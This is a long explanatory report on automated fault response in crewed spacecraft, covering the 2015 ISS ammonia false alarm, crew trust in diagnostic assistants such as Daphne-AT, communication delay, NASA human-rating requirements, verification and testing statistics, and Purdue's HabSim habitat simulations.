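The six crew members put on masks and went to the Russian segment twice, according to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015). The event shut down one of the two external ammonia loops, a water loop, and equipment in four modules (Boucher, *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015*, 2015).

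Here *q* was close to 1, because a crew who waited for proof might already be breathing ammonia. The rule then reduces to acting if *peL* exceeds *F*. *L* should count only the danger to the crew, because evacuation could not have saved the American segment. NASA has no adequate way to clear ammonia from the segment's air. About a day's work was lost to the false alarm. Anyone willing to give up 1,000 such days to save the crew should accept an evacuation whenever the chance of a real leak is above 0.1%, assuming evacuation works.

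Deciding when to return took much longer than deciding to leave. SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015) records that just before 9 a.m. Eastern time, about five hours after the alarm, NASA said the cause was starting to look like a faulty sensor or computer relay. The crew still stayed away. The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) reports that they opened the hatch at 3:05 p.m., wearing masks, and found no ammonia. The article gives the time since the alarm as about 11 hours, but Boucher's alarm time of 3:58 a.m. Central would make it about ten.

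The long wait was reasonable. Another hour outside meant losing about a tenth of a day's work. With the same ratio of 1,000 to 1, waiting that hour was worthwhile if it would show whether there was a leak and the chance of one was still above about 1 in 10,000. A sensor pattern that looked false could hardly establish that the chance was below that level, but an air measurement could. The threshold for returning should therefore be stricter than the one for leaving, and a pre-authorised mitigation needs both thresholds.

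After the hatch opened, NASA still had to restart the cooling loop. Universe Today's *Astronauts Safely Back inside US Space Station Segment* (2015) quotes its plan to work on this through the night and into the next day. Near Mars, the signal delay in every exchange with engineers on Earth would have lengthened that work, and the crew of a ship with a single cabin would have had to wait in masks or suits.

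## What crews do well and badly when the system asks them

Passing a decision to the crew helps only if they can judge better than the software in the time left. They may reason better from the same readings, or they may learn something the sensors can't show, for example by looking behind a panel. In the earlier example, asking a crew member was worthwhile only if they could tell a real fault from a false alarm at least 85% of the time. Experiments give some idea of how close people come to that accuracy and what helps them.

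### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and in a habitat

Researchers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT, a software assistant, to help astronauts deal with life support faults. It compares live readings with their normal ranges and with the known symptoms of each fault, then suggests likely causes and the procedure for fixing them. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, told the podcast This Week in Space (2025) that the team designed it mainly as a testbed for studying how people work with such software.

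*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 volunteers who had technical backgrounds and an average age of 25. Under time pressure, each volunteer worked through five simulated faults with the assistant and five without it. The faults included a failed carbon dioxide remover, and the volunteers made their repairs in a virtual model of a NASA habitat.

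| Average result | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Mental workload (higher is harder) | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Situational awareness, or grasp of what is going on | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The assistant raised the share of faults resolved from 54% to 82%. Both figures are below 85%, but the comparison is rough because resolving a fault takes more than recognising that it is real. The difference in situational awareness was just short of statistical significance. In the later journal paper, Josan, Dutta and Abbott add that volunteers worked faster with the assistant.

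The benefit did not carry over to HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, a NASA habitat in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days. Eight crews of engineers, pilots and other professionals used Daphne-AT there, and Texas A&M Engineering reports that it did not significantly change how long they took to resolve faults.

Selva attributes this to the good alternative the crews already had. Laboratory volunteers working without the assistant had a manual of about ten pages. The HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, modelled on those used in space station operations, that matched symptoms to causes and procedures. They also had more training and several weeks to practise. Selva suspects that such a chart is good enough for a simple or familiar fault, and perhaps faster.

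Selva expects an assistant to help more with complex or unknown faults. That is plausible but unproven, since most of the test faults came from a standard NASA simulator. The team added some failures that spread from one system to another, but all the participants knew the air was safe to breathe.

### Too much trust and too little

A crew member who trusts an assistant too much accepts wrong advice without checking it, and one who trusts it too little ignores good advice. Ideally, trust would rise and fall with the assistant's accuracy. The first Daphne-AT experiments could not test whether it does, because the assistant's answers were nearly always right.

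In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, which diagnosed faults with help from an assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed two sessions, one in which the assistant explained its recommendations and one in which it did not. The assistant's accuracy affected how well people performed and how confident they felt in their answers, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it.

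This is a warning about over-trust, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected with only ten people in each group. Each person also used the assistant at only one level of accuracy, so they couldn't compare it with a better or worse one. Selva told the podcast that in later studies, trust rose when Daphne got answers right and fell when it got them wrong. People may lower their trust after an error they notice, but a crew in flight may not discover a wrong diagnosis until the repair has failed.

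Explanations improved performance, trust and situational awareness in the 2025 study. A follow-up, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared basic explanations, which described in words how likely each cause was, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. A persuasive explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, so it should point to something the crew can check.

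Selva recalls that a couple of commercial pilots in HERA were more reluctant to rely on the assistant, and that at least one of them was also the mission commander and felt responsible for the outcome. But the trust scores do not show that experts in general trust it less. In Josan (2024), *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, the average trust score was 30.7 for the laboratory volunteers, 26.0 for 16 HERA crew members working alone, and 30.6 when the crew members worked in groups. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

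*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* reports a survey of 25 people, most of whom had experience as astronauts or on simulated missions. None favoured fully autonomous decisions, and they considered it essential that an override always be available. They demanded higher reliability in more severe scenarios. Only a fifth of those invited replied, so the sample may not be representative. Their preference for human control is also hard to satisfy, because some of the most severe faults, such as a large leak, leave the least time to ask anyone.

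### Newer assistants

Several recent assistants use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Daphne now uses one to interpret questions, but takes most of its answers from a database of equipment, normal values, faults and procedures. Relying on the database limits the topics Daphne can cover and makes fabricated answers less likely.

Knestel (2025) describes NealAI, which answers astronauts' questions about operating robots remotely. A space station crew member tried it while controlling robots from orbit. *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity* (2026) presents GAIN-AI, which guides an astronaut through spacewalk procedures on a headset display. Its developers tested the complete system on repair tasks at NASA's Johnson Space Center in May 2026, but full results are not yet available. The results so far cover the language model and the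 display separately and do not measure effects on users' performance or workload.

*COSMIC* (2026) describes an emotional support companion that its developers tried on simulated missions. Isolation and stress may affect how well a crew handles a fault, but emotional support is a different task from diagnosing a cooling loop. Of the assistants described here, only Daphne has been tested with crews handling life support failures.

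### How much the software should do by itself

If software does most of the work, people may no longer understand the system well enough to take over. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, tested this with operators of a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. The operators had one of three kinds of help:

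| Level of automation | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Guided the search for the fault | Diagnosed and repaired it |
| Medium | Diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery | Carried out the recovery |
| High | Diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery | Approved or vetoed it |

When the automation worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload. It failed completely in a tenth of the trials, and the operators had to manage alone. In those trials, the time needed to identify a fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although the researchers had expected operators at the high level to be affected most.

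Records of which information people looked at suggest this was because operators at the high level did not have to carry out the recovery, so they had time to study the fault while the automation was working. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that more automation can improve understanding if the display makes the relevant information easy to inspect. The "approve or veto" arrangement resembles an escalation in which the system has a response ready and the crew judge whether it is right.

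Most research has found otherwise. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The 2002 experiment shows that the effect can be avoided, at least in a simulation, but designers should test whether they have avoided it.

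The complete failures in that experiment also made it obvious that the operators were on their own. A confident but wrong diagnosis is harder to handle, because the crew first have to realise that it is wrong.

Skills also fade over months without use. A crew member who last restarted a cooling pump by hand in training two years earlier may remember the principle but forget the order of the valves. Regular practice on simulated faults would help, and crews could use a digital twin to base the exercises on the ship's current condition. Designers should count the crew time this takes as part of what is needed to keep people available as a backup.

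### Alarm fatigue and interrupted sleep

People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly, check less carefully or switch the alarm off. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is partly sensible. After 20 false fire alarms in a row, a station crew has good reason to suspect that dust set off the next one. But they may then assume the same about a real fire alarm, or about a different alarm that sounds similar.

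Requests for approval can have the same effect even when the software is usually right. Suppose it asks for approval once a week and its recommendation is right 98% of the time. The crew will see about one wrong recommendation a year. By the time one appears, they may have approved about 50 good ones in a row, and pressing "approve" will have become a habit.

At night, a Mars crew would also have to answer questions that ground controllers now handle. If the station's average of 29 Class 2 alarms a year were spread evenly over the day, about ten a year would sound during an eight-hour sleep period. People are groggy after waking, sometimes for half an hour or more, and may misread a display they would understand easily at midday.

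Crews may already be short of sleep when the system asks them to act. *Keeping the right time in space* describes five astronauts on missions of 10 or 16 days who slept about six and a half hours a day, and whose performance and mood tended to decline during the flight. By contrast, *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* cites several studies in which basic abilities such as reaction time, memory search and mental rotation held up in space. Results were less consistent when astronauts had to track a target while doing a second task. An emergency is more like this combined task, so good scores on simple tests are weak evidence that a crew will perform well in one.

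Some decisions can wait until morning. If a carbon dioxide remover fails at night and the spare is healthy, the system can start the spare, check that the carbon dioxide level is falling, and report the fault when the crew wake. If the spare does not start, the system should wake someone early enough for them to become fully alert before they have to act.

### What a useful request contains

The best requests are for something only a person can supply. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta et al., 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. The planned version of Daphne-AT would ask the crew member to look at the filter, then combine the answer with the sensor data to update the diagnosis.

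The next table applies this to the stuck-valve example from earlier, in a cabin of 100 cubic metres. The probabilities are illustrative, as before.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Carbon dioxide has reached 3 mmHg and is rising on both sensors; air flow through the absorbent bed is low |
| Possible causes | Stuck valve 78%, worn bed 22%, faulty sensor under 1% |
| A check the crew can make | Open the panel and look at the valve. If it is out of position, a stuck valve is 99% likely; if not, 7% |
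| Alternatives | Start the spare remover now, or try to free the valve first and save wear on the spare |
| Time left | 126 minutes until 4.5 mmHg; the system needs an answer within 86 |
| If nobody answers | The system starts the spare after 86 minutes |

The crew need the evidence and the check to judge whether to trust the diagnosis, and the deadline to decide whether to finish what they are doing first. If they know the default, they can choose not to answer, which is reasonable if they agree with it and are busy with something more urgent.

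A request can also contain too much information. Selva describes a balance between explaining enough and overloading the user, and the team is still testing displays to find it. The first screen could show the action, the deadline and the default, and the crew could open the remaining details from there.

### Crews and controllers under delay

The crew can pass the question on to Earth if there is time. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 experiments from about 20 years of research. Only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. The first four rows of this table come from that review, and the last comes from a trial, *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

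| Who took part, and the task | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory teams repairing simulated system failures | None or 5 minutes | Repairs took longer with the delay, mainly when teams communicated by voice |
| Space station astronauts and their controllers, doing assigned tasks | None or 50 seconds | Well-being and the quality of communication fell with the delay |
| HERA crews passing on messages | None or 3 minutes | Four in five messages reached their destination without the delay, and one in five with it |
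| Field crews and scientists exploring as if on Mars | 5 or 10 minutes | The scientists were more "frantic" at 5 minutes and more measured at 10 |
| Novices stitching a simulated wound under remote instruction | Almost none or 4 seconds | The delay slowed the work, less so by the fifth stitch, without reducing its quality |

The station study is the only one done in space. According to I-Connect007, three crew members carried out six tasks without a communication delay and four with one. Three people are too few to support firm conclusions, and Kintz and Palinkas report in *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station* that the astronauts thought the range of tasks was too narrow.

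Delay can have some benefits. In the laboratory repair study, teams without a delay may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs. In tests at NASA's Deep Space Habitat, delay reduced the crew's workload when they had tools designed for working without constant help, but increased the flight controllers' workload with or without those tools. The explorers' results suggest that an intermediate delay creates a separate problem, because people on Earth still hope to influence events and rush to do so.

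Training also helps crews handle communication delays. Crews trained in a protocol that helps people track the topics and order of delayed messages rated their exchanges with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on normal ones. Untrained crews rated them much lower. *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* found in a spaceflight simulation that delay hurt performance by making it harder for team members to focus on the same things, and that experience with the task reduced this effect. But people who had lived or worked with delay told Karasinski and colleagues that crews and controllers tend to overestimate how well they will cope, so training should include practice as well as instructions.

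Research on communication delays poorly covers the longest Mars delays and those typical of the coming lunar missions. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, found four papers on problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all of which used five minutes one way rather than the maximum of 22. They found only one result at a typical lunar delay, from a study of air traffic control. Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, planned to fill part of the lunar gap by testing pairs of a "crewmember" and a "flight controller" at six delays from 0 to 12 seconds.

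### When a command from Earth arrives too late

When Mars is near its farthest from Earth, a command that took controllers 15 minutes to work out would reach a ship there 59 minutes after the ship sent the data the command was based on. If relevant conditions change once every six hours on average, there is a 15% chance that they have changed in that time. In an emergency where they change once an hour on average, the chance is 63%.

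On the imaginary ship with two carbon dioxide removers, controllers see both running and send a command to switch off remover 2 for an inspection. Before the command arrives, Loop A leaks and the onboard software shuts down remover 1. If the ship then executes the command, nothing will be removing carbon dioxide from the air, even though the controllers' decision was correct for the state they saw.

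In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues expect that controllers would not risk sending commands "in the blind" during an emergency near Mars. Controllers could send the crew advice instead, but it would go out of date just as quickly. HERA crews ignored messages from mission control that were outdated or irrelevant to what they were doing. Ignoring them was often sensible, but a crew that makes a habit of it could miss a late message that still matters.

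Controllers can make commands that arrive late safer by stating the assumptions behind them. The command to the imaginary ship could read "switch off remover 2 if remover 1 is running, and only before 14:00". The vehicle system manager would check both conditions on arrival, reject the command if either failed, and report why. Advice to the crew could include the time of the readings it was based on and a list of changes that would make it invalid.

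### Who has the final say

Requirement 4.4.2 of NASA's human-rating standard lets the crew override "higher level software control and automation", such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, when the transition to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". The condition concerns the transition itself, so designers cannot use it to lock out a crew just because they expect people to make worse decisions than the software.

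The requirement does not specify who judges whether a switch would be catastrophic. Designers can judge this before flight by analysing each function in each phase, but they cannot foresee every combination of damage. Onboard software has current data, but the fault that made the crew want to take over may also have corrupted that data. The crew may have information the software lacks, but not know what will stop working during the handover. Designers could reasonably block the switch at a short, fixed list of moments. At all other times, the software would warn the crew of any danger it detects and let them proceed after a second, deliberate confirmation.

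Good design can shorten that list. Suppose Orion's software is holding the cabin at 55 kPa while air escapes through a one-square-centimetre hole, and a crew member takes over the gas supply. If the supply stops for one minute during the handover, the pressure falls to about 52 kPa. If it stops for ten minutes because the crew member cannot find the right setting, the pressure falls to about 30 kPa, which could kill anyone not yet in a suit. Designers can remove this danger by keeping the automatic supply running until a manual command replaces it.

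When crew and system disagree, the weight the crew's opinion deserves depends on how often the crew is right and how strong the system's evidence is. In the earlier example, an alarm had a 5% chance of being real, and acting was worthwhile if that chance exceeded 1%. If a crew member who is right 85% of the time calls the alarm false, the chance falls to 0.9%, which is just low enough to justify doing nothing. But if a second sensor also indicates a fault, the chance is 33% before the crew member responds and 8% after the same opinion. The crew member would then have to be right 98% of the time to justify a veto.

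That calculation assumes that the crew member adds only an opinion based on general experience. Someone who has opened the panel and seen an undamaged pipe has new evidence, which may outweigh both sensors. The system should therefore display the reasons for its diagnosis and prompt the crew to report what they have seen. If they still want to override it, the system should comply, keep monitoring, and raise a new alarm if the readings get worse, rather than reverse their decision without telling them.

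Low oxygen is a harder case, because it can impair people's judgement without their noticing. Asking a second crew member to confirm helps little when both breathe the same air, and Earth may be too far away to answer in time. The crew should put on oxygen masks before deciding anything else. The system should also treat silence differently from a decision to override the default action, because a crew that has not answered may be unconscious.

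### How much to ask of a small crew

One view is that crews must remain the problem solvers, because fault tables and pre-authorised mitigations cover only what engineers have foreseen. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues argue in their study of past anomalies that an urgent fault of unknown origin requires creativity and an understanding of how systems interact, and that no single procedure will resolve it. On Apollo 13, controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the normal procedure for transferring navigation data to the lunar module took about 20. They shortened the procedure as they went, reading out steps and answering the crew's questions. Near Mars, the crew would have had to shorten the procedure themselves.

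In August 2025 Selva thought that AI agents were not yet ready to replace mission control, and that reasoning and planning would need another generation of AI. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date. But a crew would need evidence from realistic spacecraft faults before relying on such a model for a problem its designers had not foreseen.

The opposite view is that the system should ask a small, tired crew as little as possible. In the replay that sets the 2013 cooling failure near Mars, all four astronauts are busy almost immediately. One restarts the pump while another checks each step, and the other two decide what to switch off or move to the second loop. They also have to exchange messages with Earth. A question about a minor fault elsewhere would take someone away from work that is keeping the ship running. The 2002 automation experiment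 also supports this view, since operators who had less to do by hand had more time to understand the fault.

The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different faults. If the response is reversible, software can handle a familiar fault and tell the crew later. This leaves the crew more attention for unfamiliar faults, and automatic safing may also give them more time. Even for an unfamiliar fault, the system should handle the routine steps and ask the crew only for observations or choices it cannot make itself.

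A crew who never handle easy faults will be poorly prepared for a hard one. When a minor fault can wait for hours and the crew aren't busy, the system could offer it to them as practice before dealing with it, even though the software would be quicker.

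## What would justify trusting the system with lives

Some responses will run with nobody checking them, because the crew are asleep or hurt, or the fault develops too fast for them to step in. Someone has to decide before launch whether this is acceptable. Assurance is the evidence used to make that decision, and the argument from that evidence that the system will keep the risk to the crew acceptably low under stated conditions.

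Reliability is a different property, the probability that something does its specified job for a given time. On the imaginary ship with two carbon dioxide removers, software that disconnected power line 2 at every short circuit would be perfectly reliable, but it would leave neither remover running if remover 1 were already off. Good average performance is not enough either. A controller that holds carbon dioxide at 1.8 mmHg all year except for one night at 15 has a better average than one that always holds it at 2.5, but the second is safer.

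The stated conditions matter because evidence from an empty habitat may not apply once people move in. In the 2018 habitat demonstration, the cabin air fan was among the first loads the software shed, which would be dangerous with a crew aboard.

### What NASA requires

NASA certifies crewed vehicles for defined missions through a process called human rating. NASA (2023) sets out the technical requirements in its standard NASA-STD-8719.29. These bear most directly on automated fault response:

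| Requirement | What the ship must do | Example in life support |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2 | Meet limits on the calculated risk to the crew, with a specified degree of certainty | The calculation includes the chance that both carbon dioxide removers fail |
| 4.3.1 | Tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event | One remover can fail and the other is enough |
| 4.3.2 | Do so without emergency equipment | Breathing masks do not count as the backup |
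| 4.3.3 and 4.3.4 | Tolerate a mistaken operator action, even after one failure | With remover 1 broken, one wrong command must not lead to a death |
| 4.3.5 | Be able to mitigate dangerous behaviour by critical software | Something can intervene if the software keeps closing the wrong valve |
| 4.3.9 | Run functions autonomously if losing them would be catastrophic | Air, pressure and cooling do not depend on a link to Earth |

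In this standard, "autonomous" means independent of Earth, so a ship whose crew had to start the spare remover by hand could meet requirement 4.3.9. NASA's *HR-39*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, interprets the requirement more strictly and calls for a ship that can put itself into a safe state without the crew or the ground, because the crew may be absent or incapacitated. The handbook is guidance, so designers could satisfy the wording of the standard without planning for an unconscious crew. Its interpretation is safer for a fault such as falling oxygen.

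The standard is inconsistent about pressure suits. It cites suits worn during re-entry as an example of a backup for cabin pressure, but excludes launch and entry suits from what counts as failure tolerance. That matters for a vehicle like Orion, which responds to a leak by holding the pressure while the crew put on their suits. Structural failure of the hull is exempt from the single-failure rule if designers meet approved standards and strength margins.

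NASA treats software differently from hardware. *7.24*, another NASA handbook page, places human-rated software in Class A of the agency's software engineering rules and lists 14 of the standard's requirements as related to software, but the limit on calculated risk is not among them. NASA relies more on controlling how engineers write and test the code, and on being able to contain its errors. It explains in the standard that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour.

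### The deep-space requirements

A separate NASA document, HEOMD-003, covers landers, habitats and other systems for missions beyond low Earth orbit, while Orion and its rocket remain under the agency's older rules. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) presents Revision B of HEOMD-003, which took effect on 21 May 2024. Most of its safety requirements closely match those in NASA-STD-8719.29, but some of the differences affect fault response.

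Requirement 5.2.10 uses the clearer phrase "autonomous-from-Earth". It also allows an exception for hazards that are slow to take effect when a return vehicle is present, because the crew can leave. This could cover a slow loss of water recovery on the Moon. The exception would help little on the way to Mars, where a return vehicle may be attached but home is months away. Bayt lets each programme decide how much autonomy to have beyond independence from Earth, with the goal of making critical functions fully independent of external control.

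The document also gives more detail on software common-mode failure, in which several computers running the same program meet the same unexpected condition and fail together. Three identical computers are no protection against this. Bayt offers three options:

- **Tolerate it.** A different system, possibly with different software, takes over and fully controls the hazard. Bayt prefers this option wherever it is possible.
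- **Recover from it.** The crew or an automatic function restarts the software before the hazard becomes catastrophic. This needs enough time to criticality.
- **Accept the risk.** The programme justifies flying through periods in which neither of the other options would work in time.

In the 100-cubic-metre cabin used earlier, carbon dioxide takes 3.5 hours to rise from 2 to 4.5 mmHg, so a 20-minute restart would be acceptable, though it might not be during a landing.

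Both documents may change. NASA has revised HEOMD-003 twice since 2021 and has deferred many comments on NASA-STD-8719.29 to a future edition. Designers need to confirm which edition applies to their vehicle.

### Analysis and proof

Hazard analysis identifies ways the ship could hurt people. Engineers usually work both backward from bad outcomes and forward from failed parts. To build a fault tree, they start with an outcome such as "nothing is removing carbon dioxide" and trace back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part could fail and follow the consequences forward. The fault tree is better at revealing combinations. On the imaginary ship, it would show that a leak in Loop A and a short on line 2 together stop both removers. Both methods miss causes that nobody on the team thinks of.

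Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design always obeys a stated rule. One common tool, a model checker, explores every state that a model of the system can reach. A very small model of the imaginary ship has four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 possible states: whether Loop A is leaking, whether line 2 has shorted, and whether each of the two removers is on. Engineers state the rule "at least one remover is on". The checker searches for a way to break it and finds the same leak followed by the same short, with the software turning off one remover after each. Engineers then change the responses and run the search again.

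A successful search is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of cases, because it covers every order of events in the model. But 50 yes-or-no facts have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so engineers often have to simplify the model. The proof also applies only to the model, which may differ from the ship. A model of the station's Russian computers would have missed their 2007 failure unless it included a false "off" command from the power monitor.

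### Tests and flight experience

NASA's handbook calls for tests that cover all safety-critical code, using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The Loop A response described earlier has six conditions: the tank level is dropping, the pump pressure is falling, Loop B works, remover 2 works, the ship is not docking, and the engine is not firing. These can combine in 64 ways, but seven tests can satisfy the criterion. One test has all six conditions met, and each of the other six has a different condition unmet.

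Such tests can reveal a condition that engineers coded wrongly, but not one they left out. The response that disconnected line 2 would have passed full coverage tests even though it lacked the condition "remover 1 is running".

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as cutting power to a computer, corrupting a message or holding a valve shut, and watch how the system responds. This tests the whole chain from sensor to repair, including interactions that the analysis overlooked. A team that injects only the faults in its own fault table mostly learns whether the software can recognise faults the team already knew about. The test is better if an independent team chooses the faults and keeps them secret from the developers.

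Operating history is evidence from real equipment in real conditions. Bayt asks about it when a programme seeks an exemption from failure tolerance requirements, and requires engineers to check that older equipment suits its new environment. But a long history can include little about the case that matters. The station's automatic fire response has run at least 20 times when there was no fire, so its record is good evidence about false alarms but almost none about fires.

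Flight tests fill part of this gap. Bayt prefers an uncrewed test before a crewed one, and explains that test flights also check the models used in the other analyses. Engineers need those models to predict behaviour at the limits of the design, where they would not deliberately take a crew.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a response has an unknown probability *p* of failing each time it is needed. The chance of *n* independent tests with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

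(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The rule is accurate when *n* is above about 30, and the table uses the exact formula for the smallest case. The table's last column assumes five urgent faults, about as many as the station would have in three years at its rate of 1.7 a year.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate the tests cannot rule out | Chance of at least one failure in five faults at that rate |
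|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 92% |
| 30 | 10% | 41% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Three hundred tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests alone cannot establish that. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then fixed the fault, they could not simply assume that the other 299 results applied to the changed software. The first row matches the number of scenarios with a fault or disruption in the 2018 habitat demonstration.

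The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the faults that will happen in flight. Three hundred simulations of the same leak with slightly different sensor noise are closer to one test than to 300. Spreading 300 tests evenly over 30 kinds of fault gives ten of each, and ten tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 26% for that kind.

Flight experience accumulates even more slowly. If a function has never failed in *T* years, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*T* a year. After 25 years without a failure, the chance of one during a three-year mission could still be as high as 30%. To show from experience alone that the chance is below one in 1,000, a programme would need about 9,000 years of failure-free operation.

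No crewed programme can do that many realistic tests on complete hardware, so the argument has to combine proof that the rules do not conflict, results from many simulated faults, enough hardware tests to show that the simulation is accurate, and a backup that limits the harm if all of these have missed something. NASA similarly states in its standard that a calculated risk to the crew is not enough to show that a system is safe.

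### Purdue's simulated habitat

HabSim is a computer model of a lunar habitat from Purdue University's Resilient Extraterrestrial Habitats Institute (Azimi, Lund and colleagues, *HabSim*). It connects models of the structure, its protective soil layer, the air in two zones, the power supply, and the equipment that controls temperature and pressure. Users can simulate six kinds of disruption: a micrometeorite strike, a fire, a moonquake, an airlock leak, a coolant leak in the nuclear power system, or a faulty sensor. These can damage 28 components, and the damage can spread.

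In the sample run, a micrometeorite hits after 500 seconds and goes through the soil and the wall. Debris damages two power converters and some of the batteries, so the power supply shrinks while the system that holds pressure and temperature needs more power to make up for the leak. The software detects the damage one second after the impact and closes the door between the zones 99 seconds later. A robot replaces the batteries first, because the pressure control depends on them, and starts on the hole 460 seconds after the impact. The batteries then carry the load until the robot has repaired the converter for the nuclear supply, 25 minutes after the impact.

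The run shows why "repair the leak first" may be a poor rule, but it is weaker evidence that a crew would survive. The lowest pressures in the paper are 3 kPa in the damaged zone and 7.2 kPa in the other zone, where the crew is. People would lose consciousness within seconds at 7.2 kPa, so the reported figures may be ten times too low.

In *HabSim*, Vaccino, Lund and colleagues (2025) used the model to simulate a fire. Heat made the fans and a compressor less efficient, so they drew more power. The heat then cut the efficiency of the energy storage by 60% and damaged a condenser, which raised demand again. Supply still exceeded demand, so there was no power cut. The temperature exceeded the safe range for people 50 seconds after the fire began, but the software, which relied on temperature and pressure sensors, did not detect the fire until about 500 seconds later.

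They then ran 100 fires, combining ten rates of spread with ten detection times. Equipment began to suffer irreversible damage when detection took more than 470 seconds and the fire spread at 1.04 mm a second. A designer could use such a boundary to set a requirement for the detectors. But the team set the point of irreversible damage at 350 kelvin (77 °C), which is far too hot for a crew, so people would need a much earlier limit. The 3/*n* rule also does not apply to these 100 runs, because the team chose them to map a boundary, not to sample the fires a habitat would have.

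The measure they used needs care as well. It is called the response margin:

M = 1 − (time to control the hazard) / (time until irreversible damage)

If a crew needs 300 seconds to put out a fire that would cause lasting damage after 600, the margin is 0.5 and they succeed. Failure begins at zero by this formula, but Vaccino and colleagues count any value below 1 as a failure in their plot, so their threshold should be recalculated before anyone uses it.

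Purdue University's *HabSim* article reports a related study of a micrometeorite strike while a crew was entering a habitat after dormancy. Responses that dealt with only one problem did not return the habitat to normal. The best plan was to clean dust off the nuclear radiators and compensate for the falling temperature and pressure.

### When saving power threatens the cabin

*HabSim-HMS*, by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, describes the part of the simulator that diagnoses faults and schedules repairs. The first version used rules written by experts. As the team added more complex failures, the rules became too numerous to manage, so they added a table linking faults to effects, similar to the fault tables described earlier. The system now handles 30 failure modes.

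In one of their examples, an operator on Earth controls a habitat under a communications delay. A meteorite destroys the nuclear generator, which supplied 1.5 of the habitat's 2 kilowatts. The operator's model predicts the battery will become critical in eight minutes, so the operator turns off the thermal control. The battery begins to recharge, but the next forecast shows the cabin temperature becoming critical before another command could arrive. The operator has to turn the heating back on, then uses the model to compare schedules that protect both the battery and the cabin temperature.

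The example clearly shows one sensible action causing the next emergency, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. A 150-kilowatt-hour battery at 29% charge holds 43.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 2-kilowatt habitat for almost a day. The eight-minute warning makes sense only if the critical level was just below the starting charge.

### What the simulations assume

HabSim's main weakness as evidence is that it takes for granted much of what a fault response system must be shown to do. In the version Azimi and colleagues describe, all but one of the fault detectors are idealised and report the exact condition of the equipment, and the repair robot never makes a mistake. The life support model covers temperature and pressure but not functions such as water recovery, which could be added later. HabSim can show how damage spreads and which repair orders work, but it provides little evidence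 about whether real software would diagnose the damage correctly.

Purdue's physical testbed can reduce that gap. Space Settlement Progress' *Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute at Purdue University releases its Impact Report* (2025) calls it Human-Centered Autonomous Resilient Space Habitats (HARSH) and describes it as the physical check on work developed in HabSim. Manikkan and colleagues list the structure, indoor air, thermal equipment, communications and sensors as physical, but the soil layer is simulated.

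Software running on HARSH has to cope with real noise and missing sensors. When tested there, the thermal twin missed a damaged panel that had no sensor, a mistake an idealised detector could not make. But that test covered only one kind of damage and its effect on temperature. The findings about failures spreading between power, air and heat come from the simulator and still need to be reproduced on hardware.

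### Run-time assurance, step by step

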